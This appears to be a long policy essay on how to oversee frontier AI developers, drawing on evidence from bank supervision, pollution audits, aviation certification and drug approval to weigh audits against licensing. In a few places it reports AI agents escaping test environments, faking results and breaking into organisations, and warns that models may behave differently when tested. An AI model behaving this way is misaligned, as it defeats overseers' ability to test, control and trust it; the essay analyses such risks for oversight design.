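Regulators can require checks after incidents as well as on a fixed schedule. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Anthropic's review shows how much a check prompted by an incident can find, and how quickly.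 But the review began only because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure. Otherwise, Anthropic might have taken much longer to discover that Claude had broken into three organisations.

### Evidence from banks and heart stents

Nobody has yet measured whether frequent checks make AI developers safer, but economists have studied a similar question for banks. American law normally requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, but it lets small banks in good condition go 18 months. The size limit for the longer interval was $250 million in assets until 2007, when it rose to $500 million. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2014), by Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu, compared banks just above and just below the limit. These banks were otherwise much alike, so differences in their results were probably due to how often they were examined. The banks that had to be examined more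 often lost less money on bad loans, had fewer borrowers behind on their payments, and made higher profits.

The two schedules differed by only six months and used the same kind of examination, so the result is encouraging for anyone who favours frequent checks. The examinations also didn't make the banks less profitable, which is reassuring about cost. But the study compared one periodic schedule with another, so it can't show that continuous supervision works better than an annual audit. The banks were also small, and their examiners knew how to recognise a bad loan. Someone examining an AI developer without knowing what a dangerous model looks like might gain much less from a second visit.

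In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened after the regulator of American savings and loan institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Only 11 of the office's 48 supervisory staff made the move. Examinations became less frequent while the regulator hired and trained replacements, though the written rules stayed the same. Compared with similar institutions elsewhere, those in the affected region grew faster, put more money into risky property lending and were more likely to fail.

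The result suggests that written rules don't restrain companies very well when few people are checking, which should worry a government that passes an AI law but leaves the agency short of staff. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Savings institutions in the 1980s had an unusually strong temptation to gamble because federal insurance protected their depositors if the bets failed. AI developers also keep the profits from a risk while others bear much of the harm, but they stand to lose customers and employees after an accident. The study also concerns the loss of an experienced office, and a new AI supervisor would have to build up that experience before its presence had the same effect.

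In the third study, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town weighed testing before release against learning afterwards by comparing the European and American markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. During the study period, 2004 to 2013, American regulators demanded much more clinical trial evidence than European ones. European patients got new stents earlier and had more to choose from, but their doctors had to learn more about each stent's quality by using it. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance between risk and access, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. They also estimated that closer monitoring of stents already in use could increase the total benefit by as much as 24%.

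Their findings support testing before release and checking afterwards, which few people in the AI debate would dispute. The balance they found between the two is harder to apply to AI. A stent doesn't change after a surgeon implants it, so every patient adds to what doctors know about that design, and a bad stent harms patients one at a time. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 after six weeks, which left little time to learn from experience, and the worst AI accidents might do all their damage at once. Both differences strengthen the case for testing before release. But a stent maker's laboratory tests don't expose the public to the new design, whereas AI developers' agents reached real companies' systems during tests. Testing before release therefore protects the public only if somebody also checks how the developer runs its tests.

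## Whether auditors and regulators can find out the truth

An auditor checking how a developer runs its tests must be able to recognise a problem and willing to report it. Even an honest auditor will miss a dangerous model if the test is poor, and an expert may leave the danger out of the report to keep a client. There is good experimental evidence on how to make auditors more honest, though most of it comes from textile factories. The evidence on whether anyone can reliably judge a frontier model is less encouraging.

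### What made pollution auditors more honest

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, though the rules seemed strict in other ways. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review.

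Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, and left about half under the old rules. They assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

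Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory complying. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better firms.

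About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extremely high readings are capped.

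The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be penalised after an honest report, so hardly any more readings met the legal limit. The regulator cut off a factory's utilities or threatened closure over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found emissions more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when emissions were only slightly over. This suggests that honest AI audits would change little at a company that expected no penalty for a bad result.

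The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

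In 2015, Gujarat adopted a statewide system in which software assigned auditors at random and factories paid a fixed fee. The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show whether the engineers who repeat the readings would eventually collude with the auditors.

### Inspecting the financial auditors

American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board now inspects those auditors. After the inspections began, investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements and traded more when companies filed their annual reports, which suggests they trusted the figures more. The inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year, so researchers could separate the effect from other changes in the market.

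The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found similar evidence in a 2016 study. Some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, so he could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with others who didn't. Those who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Inspection therefore seems to improve audits even when the client pays, so it could still help if central payment is politically unrealistic.

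It is harder to tell how many bad audits remain. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that when inspectors criticise an audit, they usually mean that the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025, only one led a company to correct its accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but an auditor who gathers too little evidence is less likely to find errors in the accounts.

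Who pays for an assessment can still affect its result. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

### Who would choose and pay an AI auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents an obvious form of bribery, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract. Gujarat's old system failed even though it limited how long an auditor could keep a client.

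The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have more reason to be accurate, because they could lose their licences over models that fell short. But that might happen years later, and only if somebody noticed the failure. Developers would also still choose their verifiers. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to what worked in Gujarat, because the government would eventually assign a verifier to each area of risk.

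Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

In a frontier AI version of the Gujarat scheme, Larch, the hypothetical developer, and its rivals might pay into a fund. A public body would use the money to assign each company an auditor, and would send a second team to repeat a fifth of the auditor's checks. If Larch's audit costs $5 million, the repeat checks might add about $1 million, or 0.05% of Larch's annual revenue.

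Assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of what the previous one had learned, because an outsider might need months to understand Larch's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries. A three-year assignment would let the auditor learn the company without giving Larch the power to dismiss her.

Repeat checks are harder to adapt to AI audits. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that one of them is careless or lying. A second AI auditor could similarly check whether Larch approved an internal use before it began, or rerun a capability test on a saved copy of the model. But if the auditors disagreed about whether Larch's safeguards were adequate, no measurement would show who was right. An accuracy bonus could then reward auditors for agreeing with each other.

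### Knowing where to look

Honest inspectors also have to look in the right place. In a second Gujarat experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied inspections by the regulator's own staff (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). According to J-PAL's summary, 481 of the 960 factories in the sample got extra inspections. Each could expect at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

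The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections but only slightly improved compliance. The researchers assigned these visits at random, whereas officials concentrated theirs on factories they suspected of polluting. Half the factories got fewer than one visit a year from officials, while those expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, a figure that depends on the researchers' model as well as on the experiment. The researchers also found that officials had poor information about which factories were polluting, so better monitoring would have helped.

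These results support giving AI supervisors discretion over what to examine, despite the risk that some will grow too close to a company. Random checks are especially weak against rare events. Anthropic's review found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. If each was a single run, someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Searching for runs that had reached the internet would probably have worked much better, but someone first had to suspect that supposedly offline runs could reach it.

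### What a test of a frontier model can establish

A test is most informative when a model does something dangerous. If testers get it to break into a well-defended network, they know that it can. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time.

Tests can also compare safeguards. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had got round the safeguards of every system they tested, but that doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get round the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the newer model would resist a determined attacker who worked on it for a month.

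Even a long run of clean tests can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p equals 3/n. So after 3,000 clean tests, Larch can be 95% confident only that its model misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, it could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million clean tests.

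That calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, warned in February that models may behave differently when tested.

The most capable models are among the hardest to measure. METR can reliably measure a model's ability to complete tasks of up to about 16 hours. Beyond that, evaluators can tell that a model has passed this level, but not by how much. A rule that requires stronger safeguards at 16 hours could still work, but a 100-hour threshold would need new tests.

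Auditors can investigate some important questions without testing a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on a model from checks on the systems around it and on how the company makes decisions. For example, a security auditor can use established methods to investigate whether a thief could copy the parameters from Larch's servers, which a model test can't show.

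| What an auditor checks | Example at Larch | How quickly the finding goes out of date | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether it can plan a cyberattack | Quickly | Scarce AI safety specialists |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring software records forbidden access | More slowly | Many ordinary IT and security auditors |
| The company's decisions | Who has the authority to stop a release | Slowest | Auditors with experience of corporate governance |

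The ratings come from Gomez and colleagues, and the examples are illustrative. They suggest that some auditing should go ahead despite the shortage of specialists. An ordinary IT auditor could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but probably couldn't judge whether the monitoring would detect a model hiding its intentions.

### How many assessors there are and what they can see

Nobody has a reliable count of qualified frontier AI auditors, partly because there is no agreed qualification. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and for rapid growth in the number of auditors.

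Gomez and colleagues name three outside organisations that developers use to evaluate their models. METR tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for hacking. These are only examples, and government institutes also test models. Even so, the pool is small for a lottery. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only one or two organisations are good at testing for deception, Larch will get one of them whoever chooses.

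A small pool also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits, and it still needs developers to give it access. A commercial auditor with five possible clients would be under more pressure, since losing one could cost it a fifth of its income.

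People also move between the companies, the government and the organisations that study them. *Trust but Verify* lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. These moves show that the same few people are in demand in all three places, but they are not evidence that anyone's work was biased. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. These would reduce conflicts of interest but make the shortage of qualified people worse.

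Access limits what even good assessors can find. Most outside assessments at the start of 2026 relied on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that gave assessors more access usually did so under private contracts, and could influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. An outsider reading a favourable report therefore couldn't tell whether the company had softened it or withheld a worse one.

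In late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside reviewers checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, and the risks of internal use remained largely unexamined. METR's assessment in early 2026 did cover internal models, but only at companies that had volunteered. A legal right of access, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would let a compliance auditor into a company that hadn't volunteered.

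### Leaving the checks to the company

A regulator without enough experts can let the company do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's designs on the government's behalf. About 1,500 employees had this role around the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

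The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. Only one of the two was charged, and a jury later acquitted him.

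The FAA had too few people to follow the design closely, and the people who did follow it worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. An AI regulator that accepted Larch's own test results would have the same problem, because the engineers running the tests would know that a bad result could delay the launch.

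Defenders of delegation usually argue that no regulator can match a company's expertise alone. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American air travel had also become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating more. *Trust but Verify* accepts a similar division of labour for AI. Developers, who have much of the expertise, would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies would verify it.

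This defence is persuasive, but it doesn't settle which checks the regulator should keep for itself. In 2020 Congress preserved delegation but required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who do its work, restricted interference with them, and obliged manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. An AI regulator could similarly let Larch run most tests, repeat a sample itself, and take charge of testing anything new or substantially changed. It would then have examined October's training closely, as the FAA should have re-examined the MAX software when Boeing made it more powerful.

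### Which design suffers most from weak tests

Uncertain test results weaken approval before release the most, because the regulator has to turn each one into a yes or a no. Suppose developers apply to release 200 models, of which ten are dangerous, and the test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator refuses 25 models, 19 of which are safe, and approves 175, four of which are dangerous. A model's chance of being dangerous falls from 5% before the test to 2.3% after a pass, which is an improvement but much less than most people would expect from a government's approval.

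If the regulator refuses every model with a doubtful result, it will catch more of the ten dangerous models but also refuse more of the 190 safe ones. Deciding whether to approve a model before training is even harder, because there is no finished model to test.

A supervisor can use the same weak test with less at stake. If it flags Larch's model, officials can read the logs, interview the engineers and run a different test before deciding what to do. If the model passes, they can keep monitoring it. A licence renewal depends less on the test than a release decision does, because the authority can also consider years of incidents and how the company handled them, though a new company would have no such record.

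The compliance audit depends least on the quality of the tests, because the auditor only has to check whether Larch ran the test it promised. It depends more on whether she is willing to report what she finds, since Larch chooses and pays her.

Requiring approval could still be worthwhile with a weak test. In the example, it stops six dangerous models, and if each could have killed thousands of people, stopping them may justify 19 mistaken refusals. Those refusals would do less harm if developers could quickly get a second test by a different team. A company with other models to sell can survive a mistaken refusal more easily than a start-up with only one.

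## Whether licensing protects established companies

A mistaken refusal is one of several ways oversight can hurt a start-up more than an established company. Some compliance work costs about the same whatever a company's size. A newcomer may also have to pay for staff and chips while it waits for a decision, and it may not know what evidence officials will accept. Its established rivals may have helped write the standard it has to meet. Each licensing design creates a different mix of these obstacles, and they need different remedies, though opponents of licensing often treat them as a single problem.

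| Obstacle for a newcomer | One-off approval | Renewable licence | Continuous supervision | Annual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | A safety case or set of tests for each model | An application, then another at each renewal | Staff to answer officials all year, plus fees | An auditor's fee and staff time every year |
| Delay | Before training or release | Before the company can start | Only if officials can withhold permission | None |
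| Uncertainty about what will pass | High while tests are poor | High at the start and at each renewal | Moderate, because officials have discretion | Low if the company writes its own framework |
| Established companies' influence | Over the tests | Over the licence conditions | Over officials' idea of good practice | Over audit standards, and over auditors who want their business |

A slow regulator protects established companies most under a renewable licence. A company that has applied for renewal on time can keep operating while it waits, but a newcomer can't start until it gets a licence. A two-year backlog would barely affect Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, but would keep a new rival out for two years.

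A company's influence over the licensing standard is harder to detect. Suppose officials ask Larch, an established developer, how to test for deception, and Larch recommends its own method, which takes 40 specialists two months. Larch may sincerely believe this is the best test available, but a start-up with 60 employees couldn't run it. Smith, who favours licensing, warned that very complex or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies.

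### What $10 million a year means to different companies

Suppose compliance costs every covered company $10 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. If each would otherwise keep a fifth of its revenue as profit, the smaller company would lose a tenth of its profit and the larger a thousandth.

In practice, costs usually rise with a company's size, but more slowly than its revenue. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* cites government figures showing that the median audit fee in 2004 was 1.14% of revenue for the smallest American listed companies and 0.13% for the largest. That is a ninefold gap, compared with a hundredfold gap in the example.

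Ten million dollars is also small beside the cost of a frontier system, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They counted only five to ten American companies building such systems. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Newcomers therefore tend to start with a lot of money. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product, and $10 million would be 0.5% of that. Almost everyone whom a compliance cost of this size would deter is already unable to afford the necessary chips and researchers.

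That could change if frontier models became much cheaper. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the base for its 2025 reasoning model, cost about $5.6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. If a company could one day build a frontier model for $50 million in total, an extra $10 million a year would be a serious barrier.

Complying with the disclosure laws probably costs much less than $10 million. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had several language models estimate the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act as it then stood. They estimated about 1,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year, which at $300 an hour would cost $330,000 to $840,000. Guesses by language models are weak evidence, but even if the true cost were five times the highest estimate, it would be less than 1% of revenue for a company with $500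 million in revenue.

Delay can cost a start-up far more than compliance. If idle chips cost it $100 million a month, a 60-day review before training would cost about $200 million, as much as 20 years of compliance at $10 million a year. A review before release wastes less, because the company can use the chips to train its next model.

A review also takes up a larger share of a product's life if something better will soon replace it. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes a similar problem with medical devices. A patent's term starts at filing, so a longer safety assessment leaves less time to sell the device under patent. AI models can be replaced much sooner, sometimes within a few weeks of release.

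### Staying just below a threshold

A revenue threshold spares smaller companies but creates a sudden cost for those that cross it. With a threshold of $500 million, a company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays the full $10 million. A company that keeps a fifth of any extra revenue as profit would need about $50 million more revenue to recover that cost. If it expected to stop growing at $520 million, it would make more profit by stopping at $499 million.

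Some companies do stay just below a threshold to avoid regulation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires many listed companies to have an outside auditor check their internal financial controls. For most of the period researchers have studied, this applied only to companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Dharmapala (2016, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*) collected about 161,000 yearly reports of the value of these shares from 1993 to 2015. He found no unusual cluster near $75 million before the Act. After it, the number of reports just below the threshold exceeded the expected 1,334 by 257, or about 19%.

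He estimated from the size of this cluster that the requirement cost companies near the threshold a net $4 million to $6 million each, including costs and benefits in future years. Companies that repeatedly stayed just below the threshold also seemed to invest less relative to their assets. Other researchers he cites found that exempt companies cut investment, paid out more to shareholders and disclosed bad news in the quarter when the value of their shares determined whether they were exempt.

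A fast-growing AI developer would have less reason to hold down its revenue to avoid an audit. A company that doubles its revenue every year would go from $499 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and few companies would give up that growth. A compute threshold is probably easier to game because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, a developer can design a model to stay just under it. They prefer a high spending threshold, partly because it would spare start-ups and so reduce the pressure towards market concentration. But a company can stay under a spending threshold only by spending less on research, possibly including safety research.

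Exempt companies may still pay more for audits if auditors are scarce. *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation* (Diepenbrock, 2018) reports a finding by Michael Ettredge and his co-authors that audit fees rose substantially even for companies that didn't have to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that fee increases for non-profit organisations more than doubled because the supply of auditors couldn't keep up with demand. Far fewer people can audit a frontier model than a company's accounts. If Illinois's audits keep most of them busy, a start-up that wants a voluntary audit to reassure a hospital may have to pay much more or wait.

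### What audits cost small listed companies

The same $75 million threshold let researchers measure what the audits cost. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above it with companies just below it, which should otherwise have been similar. Some had altered their size to stay exempt, so he also used their figures from 2002, before they had a reason to do so. He found that the requirement made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but it also imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. According to the abstract of a 2007 draft of the paper, reproduced in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), average yearly audit fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300.

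That increase of about $512,000 was a lot for companies of this size, but it would be only 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois will require to be audited. An AI audit might cost more, since its methods are new and its specialists are expensive. Iliev studied companies that already existed, so his results are little help in estimating how many start-ups never began.

Supporters of the audits expected them to get cheaper as companies and auditors gained experience. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting researchers, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, tested this using companies on both sides of the threshold from 2004 to 2015. Over the whole period, the requirement added about 50% to audit fees and 25% to overheads. The extra cost fell in 2009 and 2010 but returned to about its early level in 2011, after regulators told auditors to examine controls more carefully. The researchers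 found no evidence that the audits made companies' accounts more reliable.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and were more positive. They agreed that smaller companies had borne a disproportionate share of the costs, but concluded that costs had declined over time, and cited surveys in which informed people reported benefits. The findings may differ partly because McCallen and her colleagues looked only at companies close to the threshold. The McCallen results suggest that AI legislators shouldn't count on audits becoming cheap, especially if auditors have to keep learning new methods.

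### Who waits longest for approval

Drug approval offers the best evidence that a regulator can favour early companies without intending to. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) studied how long the FDA took to approve 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. The later a drug came to the market for a particular disease, the longer it waited for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry added 3.6 months to its expected approval time.

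The researchers doubted that regulatory capture explained this, because the size of the effect depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the company. It fits better with pressure from patients, who push hardest for a drug when their disease has no treatment. Once they have one, officials can take more time over the next, even if it is better. All the drugs in the study eventually won approval, so it doesn't show whether latecomers were more likely to be refused.

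An AI regulator might come under similar pressure. If a hospital had no AI system that could spot a certain cancer, its doctors would contact officials every week, but less often once Larch had supplied one. The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models, because there is no separate queue for each disease. Still, it suggests that keeping company lobbyists away from the regulator wouldn't guarantee newcomers equal treatment.

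In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern reports that the first medical device in a new category spent 34% longer in review than the next one to follow it, based on approvals from 1977 to 2007. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21. The delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Technical novelty explained little of the difference. But approval times fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, so uncertainty about what the agency wanted probably caused much of the delay. Smaller companies seemed to avoid going first. Private companies with less than $500 million in revenue made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of new ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*, which reported on an earlier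 version of her study.

Frontier AI is more like medical devices than drugs in this respect, because models vary widely and nobody has settled how to test them. But the first developers to reach a new capability are often the established ones. If Larch had to spend 28 months working out with officials how to test an autonomous research system, its rivals might gain approval in 21 months using what Larch had learned. Licensing would then help followers catch up. The delay would entrench established companies only if the pioneer was a start-up, perhaps one with a new kind of model that the existing tests didn't fit.

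A third study, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023), measured how many companies an approval system keeps out by examining what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a less strict category. For moderate-risk devices such as soft contact lenses, a simpler process that cost $24 million replaced the full approval process, which cost an average of $75 million. About ten times as many new companies entered, compared with similar devices whose rules hadn't changed. Entry by companies that already had other approved devices rose fourfold, and small and inexperienced companies increased their inventing most.

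Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths. When the FDA eased the rules further for lower-risk devices, harmful incidents fell, possibly because manufacturers lost their protection from lawsuits and took more care. Rogers's study is the strongest evidence here that approval can deter newcomers and that experience with a regulator gives a company a lasting advantage. It is a weaker guide to AI because the FDA relaxed the rules only for devices it had monitored for years. Rogers describes testing before sale as particularly compelling for new and potentially high-risk products, a category that fits frontier models. The threat of a lawsuit is also a poor deterrent against disasters that would bankrupt the company.

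Approval can sometimes help unknown companies by giving customers a reason to trust them. In the heart stent study discussed earlier, Grennan and Town estimated that without the information from required tests, the risk would stop people from buying stents at all. A hospital might also refuse to buy from an AI start-up until someone independent had examined its model. But customers can try an AI model cheaply on their own work, which they can't do with a stent, so they need outside help mainly with dangers they can't see. A good audit could provide that help without making the start-up wait for permission.

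### Fewer apps and fewer banks

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and reduced the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. The number of apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so many of the missing apps would have become popular. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages weak ideas also discourages some very good ones.

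Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had caused much of the fall. Google began removing outdated apps on a large scale in 2018, and the number of apps in its store dropped sharply that March, about two months before the privacy law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps unaffected by the law are hard to find, because the law applies to any company that handles EU residents' data. Without a good comparison, nobody can say how much of the fall the law caused.

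Their survey of 650 German app developers avoids that problem. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey relies on developers' own explanations and misses those who had left the business, but it is good evidence that the law had some effect.

App developers are a better comparison for the thousands of small companies that might fall under Jayapal's framework than for companies that spend $1 billion on a model. If each small company had to apply for a charter before trying an idea, many cheap experiments would probably never happen. A threshold that covers only frontier developers would avoid most of this loss.

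The number of new American banks fell even more steeply, from more than 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to almost none. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), by the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimates that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without the stricter post-crisis rules that many people blamed, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. The estimate comes from a statistical model of decisions to open banks from 1976 to 2013.

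Regulation therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the fall. That estimate depends on the paper's model, and the effects of the new rules are hard to separate from those of the bad economy because both arrived at about the same time. Still, it's a useful warning for anyone who later counts AI start-ups before and after a licensing law, since a jump in chip prices could reduce the number just as easily. American banks also needed a charter and faced continuous supervision when more than 100 were opening each year. Licensing and supervision can therefore coexist with plenty of new companies if the business is profitable enough and a newcomer can start small, which a frontier AI developer can't do in the way a local bank can.

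### Making room for newcomers

If Stern's results apply to AI, publishing the licensing criteria would reduce uncertainty the most. A regulator could publish the dangers it tests for, the kinds of evidence it accepts and the score a model needs, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train models to answer them. Publication would also make it easier to see when a requirement suited only one company. For example, start-ups and academics who knew of a cheaper method than Larch's 40-person test for deception could say so in comments to the regulator.

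A fixed deadline, like the 60 days in the American AI Security Act, limits delay but may not remove an advantage that established companies already have. The FDA adopted target times for its reviews after a 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees, yet Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues found that the extra time that latecomers waited didn't change. Deadlines can also make officials hurry. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three co-authors found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline.

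British bank regulators reduce the cost of waiting in another way. Since 2013 they have let a new bank open with strict limits, including a cap on deposits, while it finishes hiring staff and building its systems. An AI regulator could similarly let a start-up begin training once inspectors had checked its security, and complete the rest of the assessment before release, so that the start-up's chips wouldn't sit idle. The regulator would have to be willing to stop the run if early tests went badly, and the start-up's investors would need to know that this might happen.

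Shared testing facilities would reduce fixed costs. If a good set of tests for whether a model can help someone make biological weapons costs $20 million to develop, five companies working separately would spend $100 million. A public laboratory could develop the tests once and charge each company only for running them. Newcomers would also depend less on tests designed by their rivals. The laboratory would need enough staff and computers to avoid adding another delay, and rules to stop the largest customers from booking all its time.

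Regulators can also scale their fees to company size. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would be $500,000 for a company with $500 million in revenue and $50 million for one with $50 billion. When Congress renewed the fees for makers of generic drugs in 2017, it set a lower annual fee for companies with few approved products. Mulligan (2022) found that the lower barriers associated with that law were followed by more market entry and lower prices, although other changes at the FDA may have contributed. Scaled fees don't reduce what a company spends on compliance staff, which may be most of the cost of licensing.

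Tiered duties, like those in the FRONTIER Act, can do that. Legislators could ease the move between tiers by giving newly covered companies a year to prepare, or by starting with a smaller audit. They could also relax the rules for types of model that prove safe in use, as the FDA does with devices. They would need to set a timetable for this, since the FDA took about ten years to make the change for contact lenses. Relaxing the rules for a model merely because better ones exist would be a mistake, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after its developer replaces it.

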